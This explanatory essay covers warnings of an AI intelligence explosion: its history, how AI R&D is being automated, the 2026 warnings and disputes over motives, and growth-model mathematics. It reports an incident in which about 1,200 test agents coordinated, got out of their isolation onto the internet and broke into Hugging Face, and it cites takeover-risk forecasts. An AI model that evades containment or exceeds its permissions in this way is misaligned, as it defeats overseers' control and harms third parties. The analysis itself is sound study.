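# Warnings of an AI intelligence explosion and how governments might prepare

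## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it by its speed, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. AI R&D (research and development) covers all the work of making AI systems better, from ideas and code to training and testing. The September paper, whose 22 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, is also a public warning. They judge that the productivity gains from automating this work are still too small to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

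In an intelligence explosion, AI progress would accelerate, rather than just continue at the fast pace of recent years. One common measure of that pace is effective compute, which combines the number of calculations used to train a model with the efficiency of the methods that use them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. That is roughly the increase between GPT-3 and GPT-4, two successive generations of OpenAI's models. If growth continues at this constant rate, each further thousandfold increase will take another three years, whereas in an explosion the next one might take four months.

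Nobody has set an exact speed at which fast AI progress becomes an explosion. Davidson and colleagues decline to set a threshold and call any choice fairly arbitrary, and Chan and colleagues leave a precise test to future work. Their definitions also differ on whether progress must keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues would count a single jump to a much higher speed, even if the pace then levelled off. Chan and colleagues, writing about explosions that come from better software alone, require self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. On a strict reading, a company whose progress jumped to eight times its old speed and stayed there would meet only the first definition.

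Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The term describes a level of ability, while "intelligence explosion" refers to how fast AI improves. An explosion might produce superintelligence within months, or it might stall well short of it. Developers might also reach superintelligence slowly, without an explosion.

### From Turing's broadcast to the present argument

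Alan Turing (1951) gave an early version of the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He considered how machines might learn and so improve their own abilities. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, puts that passage alongside a 1959 text by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. By 1959, Good had described the mechanism he later named an "intelligence explosion".

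The classic statement is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which different catalogues date to 1965 or 1966. His inference, set out in steps, runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
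4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

Good's premises don't establish that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as he wrote. Even if a machine better than every human engineer could design a better machine, the new one might be only slightly better, or take a great deal of work to design. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the successors may arrive more and more slowly, even though each is cleverer than the machine that designed it. Much of the present dispute is about how large the improvements would be and how much work each would take.

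Good attached a condition to his last step that quotations often omit, which is that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, included the condition when he quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on the date.

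Later writers described an explosion that starts from less capable AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that human-level AI would lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", wrote of a "seed AI", a system just capable enough to start improving itself. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a transition that might take minutes, hours or days.

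The argument that AI researchers now make differs from all of these in the kind of system it assumes. The system only has to be able to do AI R&D, not outdo people at everything. The improvement happens across a company's whole research operation, where many copies of a model work as staff to build the next model, rather than in a program that rewrites itself in place. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published with the September paper, says that only thousands of researchers work on the most advanced AI today, and that copies of capable systems could add the equivalent of millions more. Economists and forecasters use the term "effective research workforce" for the number of human researchers whose work the available AI systems could match.

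Davidson and colleagues consider a transition of hours or days very unlikely, because computing hardware is limited and a new model takes about three months to train.

### How a developer makes a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day. Each model is a very large set of numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's output.

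The work starts when a researcher thinks of a change that might give better results for the same cost, such as altering the model's internal structure or filtering its training text differently. An engineer turns the idea into code, and the team tries it on small models because testing every idea at full size would take far too much compute (computing hardware and the calculations it performs). The team then extrapolates from the results to the large model. This is uncertain, and Chan and colleagues note that experiments using little compute may not show much about what works at the largest scales.

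The developer then begins the main training run, in which thousands of chips process an enormous body of data. This can take three months or more and produces a general model that needs further training, called post-training, to become useful. One post-training method that has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics uses problems with checkable answers. The model attempts the problems, a program marks the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of whatever led to correct answers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, credits this method with much of the recent improvement in code. Finally, the developer tests the model for ability and dangerous behaviour. Staff often start using the model immediately, before any public release, a practice known as internal deployment.

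Which of these steps can AI take over? Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. They arrange the tasks as a ladder:

- engineering, such as writing and debugging code and managing clusters of chips
- conducting experiments, including gathering data and analysing it
- ideation, meaning the choice of which experiments to propose and what to conclude from them
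- strategy and leadership, where someone decides which research programmes deserve people and compute

AI has taken on the easiest of these tasks first. Besides writing code, language models filter training data and grade solutions to problems, work that once needed human judgement. One company employee at the workshop said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by hand. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by June 2026 the company's Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, and could often find their own method when an engineer supplied only a goal. Large gaps remained in their judgement about which goals to pursue, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. This is a developer's account of its own product,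 but it fits the order of difficulty that Toner and colleagues had set out.

Parts of AI development depend on computing time and money rather than labour. A better researcher can design a more efficient training run and watch it for faults, but the chips still need weeks or months to finish it. Companies must also raise money and buy or rent hardware. Automated researchers would face the same constraints.

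### The software route and the hardware route

AI could speed up its own development by improving software or hardware. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data, code, and how a company organises its research. A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from these improvements alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. Hardware progress means better chips or more of them. Davidson and colleagues divide it into chip technology, where AI researches better designs and manufacturing processes, and chip production, where AI and robots build and run the factories.

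Each route is a loop in which better AI produces better software or hardware, which in turn produces better AI. The routes differ in how long each cycle takes. With software, the main delay is training, which takes roughly three months, though post-training can deliver gains sooner. An improved model can start work on its successor almost as soon as it is ready. A new chip design must first be manufactured. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories can start printing new chips within weeks but would take about a year to make as many as the world already has, a rough figure they infer from the growth of Nvidia's sales. New factories take years to build.

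Software work is also easier to automate. It is entirely digital, and AI companies can train models on their own records of how their staff do it. Chip research depends more on specialised knowledge that passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and its physical experiments give slow feedback. Chip production also requires mining, construction and advanced robotics. A company that wants faster AI progress therefore has strong reason to start with its own software research, and Chan and colleagues focus on the software route for the same reasons.

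Similar feedback loops have existed before. Better computer chips have long run better tools for designing chips, without causing an explosion. Chan and colleagues think the difference may be how much of the work the technology does. A design tool speeds up a few of the steps in developing the next chip, and people still do the others. An AI system that can stand in for researchers on a growing share of tasks speeds up a growing share of the whole process, including the work that leads to the next improvement.

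An intelligence explosion could still happen even if AI's improvements to software were not enough to sustain one. In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues gave software alone about an even chance of sustaining accelerating progress once AI did all the research. They put the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% with chip production added. They call these estimates, which leave out regulation and conflict, very rough. The ordering is more informative than the percentages. The routes that seem most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest to start, because they depend on factories. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible, progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only later, as AI takes over more of the industrial chain.

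### Assistance, full self-improvement and explosion

The claim that "AI is building AI" can mean three things: AI assists researchers, AI develops its successors without any human involvement, or AI progress accelerates so much that years of advances happen in months. Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

AI assistance is already routine at the leading companies. Some observers see it as the start of the loop that Good described. Others, Toner and colleagues found at their workshop, compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made the work more convenient but left people directing it.

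Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the looser term. Many writers use it for any process in which AI systems help build better successors, which then help build even better ones. Anthropic uses it only for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, a meaning that the phrase "full RSI" makes explicit. In June 2026, the company wrote that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable.

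AI assistance can grow for a long time without becoming full RSI, and Toner and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. The first follows from Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about systems with several bottlenecks. If coding and running experiments take half of a project's time and AI reduces that half to nothing, the project runs only twice as fast, because the other half still moves at human speed. The second is an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep discovering that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Salvaggio has a related doubt about the present evidence. Training on checkable problems makes models better at coding, because code is easy to check automatically, but this does not show that they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

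Full RSI could arrive without an explosion. AI systems might do all the research at a company, with each generation building the next, but progress would still fade if the easy improvements ran out faster than the systems' growing ability could make up for. Toner and colleagues call this outcome a "fizzle". Davidson and colleagues describe a similar course, in which progress speeds up when AI first replaces human researchers, then slows because the feedback loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration.

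An intelligence explosion may not require full RSI. In the expanding-pie picture, AI research could move very rapidly while people remain central to it. Chan and colleagues also cite theoretical work on economies that automate both software and hardware research, where fast enough automation could in principle trigger an explosion even if some tasks still can't be automated. A company could therefore progress faster than at any time in the field's history while still employing human researchers and leaving them in real control of its direction.

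## Who has warned of one, and why would companies warn about their own work?

I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom wrote about an intelligence explosion from outside the AI industry, years or decades before any company had a system that might start one. Many of the people who warned of one in 2026 work for the companies where it would happen. Some gave odds of one happening within the next year or two, and several asked governments to help slow their own industry.

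### Warnings from inside the companies

In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without any human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. These odds are for full recursive self-improvement, which is not the same as an intelligence explosion.

In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which reported that Claude was by then writing over 80% of the code the company merged into its systems. It added that if the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete continued, AI might handle work in 2027 that takes a person weeks. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

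Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up that phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for companies to improve their models more slowly and gave two reasons for having come round to this view. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and linked to *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei was using the term in its loose sense, since people at both companies still direct the research.

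His second reason was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given hacking tests to roughly 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), which were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. The damage was small. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, whose aims were just as far from what its developers intended, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not say how likely this was.

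Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its offices, models and training, much as an employee would have. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because companies face legal obstacles to coordinating.
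- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that this slower pace would not mean halting training, and that progress would still seem fast. He hoped to gain an extra year or two to make models safer before they reached critical levels of ability. He wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems.

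The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, posted "Dario is right," referring to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council later that month.

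### The paper of 28 September

Sixteen days after Amodei's essay, Chan and colleagues published the broadest of the year's warnings. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and senior industry figures such as Pachocki, Clark, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Another author, Dawn Song, is listed under the University of California, Berkeley, but is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

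They are most confident about automation, writing that AI is on track to do most AI R&D within a few years and possibly all of it. They are less sure that this would trigger an explosion. They write that "preliminary evidence suggests that it could", but describe the evidence as mixed and in places indirect. They also use the word "tentative" for the extrapolations that put the automation of months-long research projects at mid-2028. They add that even if AI became superhuman at nearly everything, other technology might not advance much faster, because laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

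The coverage did not convey all of this caution. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, initially reported the authors as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, although the paper's title is a question. Further down, he noted that they consider an explosion far from certain.

The authors call for urgent action despite the uncertainty because they expect progress during an explosion to outpace ordinary policymaking. Governments would therefore need to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in. "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," they write. They ask policymakers to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. The specific measures Olson lists include mandatory incident reports, independent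 evaluators and a means of pausing certain AI work.

This argument holds even if the probability of an explosion is modest, provided that the harm would be great and early preparation would be a small burden. It is much stronger for reporting rules, which impose little burden and would help show whether the warnings are right, than for a pause, which would sacrifice a great deal if they turned out to be wrong.

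### November: odds for the coming year

The tone changed in November, after the research organisation METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, largely because of AI's own contribution. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an explosion happens that year. Its members had since moved their forecasts later, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved them earlier again. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. The group roughly defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. The group also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, according to extracts quoted by the AI commentator Zvi in *Quickly, There's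 No Time*.

Paul Christiano's warning drew particular attention because of his career. He helped invent the method of training models on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He spoke for himself, not the board. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the three public lectures he gave that month. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could.

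On 16 November Christiano gave nearer-term estimates to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and he put the risk of AI taking over in that year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Dividing the second figure by the first does not give the chance that superintelligence, once built, would take over, because only the first is conditional on development continuing at full speed. Christiano said that in that case the takeover risk would be significantly above 10%.

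Christiano wants companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that a company might build something dangerous, try to hold it back, and then find that a spy had already copied it. Slowing down at that point would achieve little, because the thief could continue the work.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was much less specific. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X, adding that humanity's actions over the next year would greatly affect the world that follows. He also raised concerns about recursive self-improvement. The passage Outlook India quoted contains no odds, no definition of superintelligence and no request to governments, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

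The November forecasts each concern a different event, so they are less alike than they can look. The last two rows below come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel (2026) hosted between Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows development | About 1 in 3 |
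| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work, before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% |

Even the sceptic in this group puts the chance of an explosion within about two years at one in five. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two men agreed on a lot, including that society needs a plan either way. They differ much more about the longer run. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

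Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still expect them in a few years rather than a few months. Zvi thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but he worried that some people had started to treat it as the baseline.

### The people who disagree

Some critics doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that these models are unreliable on unfamiliar problems, disputed that month that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra amounted to human-level general intelligence. If they are right, superintelligence would need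 some new kind of system. But an explosion could begin with AI that is good only at AI research, and such AI might help find that new kind of system. LeCun's objection is therefore strongest if language models are also incapable of original research.

Others accept that AI is speeding up research but deny that the forecasts follow. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, then came to think that people were reading too much into them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argues that faster AI research is evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but does not show that an automated researcher would soon produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that takes time to collect. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the measurements. He compares forecasts based on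 test scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI can handle only much shorter tasks, and finds that the gap is widening. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less, so his findings could hold for its rivals even if METR is right about Anthropic.

In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport gives a less alarming reading of the Hugging Face attack, blaming it on negligence. Millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems, he writes, whereas OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many agents behind poor barriers. His account makes the attack weaker evidence that superintelligence is approaching. It does less to answer Amodei, who feared that a company might be equally careless with a more capable system.

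Political and business leaders have mostly disputed the remedy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, which suggests he thinks companies can make such decisions themselves. President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios, and later that month he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. Neither argument addresses the possibility Chan and colleagues have in mind, that progress might become too fast for a company or a president to react to.

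Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, questioned the warnings in June 2025, when he said in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking the technology so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that companies should develop AI in the open if they want it to be safe. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build AI safely.

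### Do the companies gain by warning?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful version of Huang's accusation. He believes that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. The company wants governments to require everyone to do the testing and auditing it already does, which would cost its rivals more than Anthropic. Karpf also observes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position.

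The same reasoning applies to regulation generally. Safety rules have fixed costs, such as staff, audits and paperwork, which a large company can spread over far more revenue than a new one. Established firms may therefore welcome rules that keep newcomers out. This is a good reason to examine who drafts the rules and which companies they cover, but a weaker one to reject rules altogether, because a rule that suits Anthropic may also reduce the danger, and legislators can exempt small developers.

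Karpf mainly objects to letting an industry police itself. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who work inside Anthropic for much less pay than the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the arrangement to be closer to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

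METR disclosed in November that Anthropic had offered one of the report's co-authors a job during METR's work at the company, Mother Jones reported. The co-author declined, and METR has since changed its policy so that anyone in that position must withdraw from the work. METR takes no money from AI companies. The job offer is the kind of pressure that Karpf had described seven weeks earlier, though it does not show that anyone altered a finding.

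However, Amodei also asked governments to make evaluators compulsory for other companies and wrote that coordination would need government support, so his position is not pure self-regulation. The dispute is more about who would write the rules and who could enforce them. Karpf would give more of that work to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, and would hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

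The financial stakes grew when Anthropic became a public company in November. Its shares rose 17% above the offer price on 19 November, the first day of trading, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Investors had already heard warnings that could also serve as advertising. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing said the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as AI doubling the earlier rate of progress. This is a disclosure of risk to regulators, but investors may take it to mean that the company's product is about to become far more valuable. Companies can face legal claims over false statements in such filings, which discourages them from inventing dangers, but they also have reason to list every danger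 they can think of.

The rise in the share price doesn't show that investors disbelieve the warnings. As the Business Times column points out, a shareholder profits if the fears are overblown and would lose everything anyway if they come true. The price reflects what Anthropic would be worth in futures where the stock market still functions, and is almost no guide to how likely other futures are.

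Anthropic's conduct gives its critics their best evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to promise that the company would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that unconditional promise. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Seven months later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, but the only step he committed Anthropic to take alone was the one on evaluators, which does not limit its speed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's findings alongside that call. Karpf writes that Amodei's proposals are open to revision whenever they get in Anthropic's way, and the February change fits that description.

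Anthropic's behaviour also fits a sincere belief in the danger. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals and barely delays the most advanced systems, so a company that feared an explosion might refuse to pause alone and still campaign for a rule that bound everyone. But a purely commercial company would also keep racing until the others agreed to stop, so we can't tell from Anthropic's behaviour which explanation is right. A step that hurt a company's own business, taken without waiting for rivals, would be better evidence. Stan reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after its agents got out of their test environments, although OpenAI had released new flagship models by the time of Anthropic's listing.

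Some of those who warn have no such business to protect. The September paper has 22 authors, five of whom have known posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta: Pachocki, Clark, Horvitz, Song and the economist Anton Korinek. The other 17 list no post at a frontier developer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and then warned publicly about superintelligence. According to Zvi, Coxon has pledged to donate his shares. Christiano asked for a pause that would bind the company whose foundation he helps oversee.

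Independent research institutes and forecasting groups also have a motive to warn, because they raise money and gain influence when people take their subject seriously. The Business Times mentions this possibility too. Those who dismiss the danger have interests as well. Nvidia sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and Meta is trying to catch up with the leading developers.

### What a motive can show

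A motive to exaggerate affects how much a warning should change anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an explosion is near. A disinterested expert would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were near and 15% of the time if it were not. On hearing her warn, the reader should raise the estimate to 60%, by Bayes' rule:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.6

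Now suppose that an executive would also warn 90% of the time if an explosion were near, but 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings attract investors. His warning should raise the estimate only from 20% to about 27%. If he would warn equally often in both cases, it should not change the estimate. The profit motive makes his warning weaker evidence, but it is not evidence that the warning is false, so it gives no reason to lower the estimate below 20%.

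The number of people warning is also less informative than it looks. Many of the November statements were reactions to the same METR report, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen. The community is small, too. Mother Jones notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, though she did not work on the report or see its unredacted version.

A company's motives matter most when readers can't check its claims. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published METR report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said the data were proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research. That is plausible, but outsiders must then rely on a company with a large financial interest and on four visiting researchers. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI then published more detailed data about its own work and found only a small increase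 in its rate of progress on a similar measure. A company that only wanted to look close to an intelligence explosion would have had little reason to publish that result.

Other parts of the case do not depend on anyone's honesty, so they are equally strong whether Amodei or Hinton presents them. For example, economists can use historical data to study whether a larger research workforce can outpace diminishing returns.

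## How could AI research speed itself up?

Discoveries tend to get harder as a field matures, so adding researchers doesn't always speed up progress. Chan and colleagues note that keeping up the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken far more research labour over time. For AI research to speed itself up, AI has to add to the research workforce faster than the research gets harder.

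In the proposed loop, better AI enlarges the effective research workforce because it can do more of the work, do it faster, or run in more copies on the same chips. The larger workforce then builds better AI, and the loop repeats.

AI research can start to speed itself up before AI does all of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that people would move to the tasks AI could not do. If AI handled 95% of the tasks, the same researchers could give the remaining 5% about 20 times as much effort. Those tasks could still hold progress back, so the feedback loop is strongest once AI can do everything human researchers do. The mathematics is also simplest at that point, and most studies start there.

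### How many researchers could AI add?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from the amount of text that a developer's chips can produce. They count it in tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI alone could generate on the order of 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. On a set of test problems in AI research, models produced about 5 × 10^5 (half a million) tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives the number of researchers:

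10^13 tokens a day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a day's research could easily be ten times higher or lower, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate is for a future system that matches top human researchers, which Chan and colleagues assume would cost about as much to run as today's models. It might cost far more at first. Eth and Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. They expect such a shortfall to last months or a few years, because models keep getting cheaper to run. The price of a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the ability, though some of the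 drop comes from cheaper hardware.

The calculation also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models goes to research, though the company needs much of it for its customers. If a tenth went to research, the central estimate would be 2 million. That would still be hundreds of times the present workforce, but it would not make progress hundreds of times faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share a limited supply of chips for experiments.

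### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how the same loop can either accelerate or die away. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Each paper slightly reduces the computing power needed to run AI. After two papers, AI needs half as much, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Whether the loop then accelerates or dies away depends on how many papers the next halving takes.

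| Doubling of the workforce | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the fizzle, the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of the workforce, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In the explosion, the number needed rises by only half each time, so the doublings get faster. If the number exactly doubled, every doubling would take two months and progress would continue at a constant rate.

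Economists have an equation for the same contest, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software, which researchers usually measure by how little computation it needs to reach a given level of ability.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises over time.
- E is the effective research workforce.
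- λ (lambda) is how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they achieve less than that, because they duplicate work and get in one another's way.
- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so a β of 1 would halve it.

In an ordinary economy, E grows only as fast as society can supply more researchers. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is progress as a proportion of the level already reached:

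(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays the same if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson describe r as the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, based on the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which progress gets harder. Whether AI crosses it depends largely on how the research is organised, including how much of each improvement carries over into the next system. AI doesn't need to reach any particular level of ability to cross it.

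### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long better software alone now takes to double training efficiency.

Here λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, and Chan and colleagues round this up to nine:

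4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks.

If λ is instead 0.80 and nothing else changes, the growth rate falls over time, so each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last. Nine doublings take about 78 months, or six and a half years.

| | λ = 1.40 | λ = 1.01 | λ = 0.80 |
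|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.39 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 76% | 100% | 116% |
| Length of the ninth doubling | Half a month | 4.5 months | 14 months |
| Nine doublings in all | 17 months | 40.5 months | 78 months |

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if adding researchers made each one more productive. Toby Ord of Oxford University writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that λ is normally at most 1 in this kind of model. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be about 0.72. Progress would still accelerate, but it would take about 23 months rather than 17 to become ten times as fast. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply.

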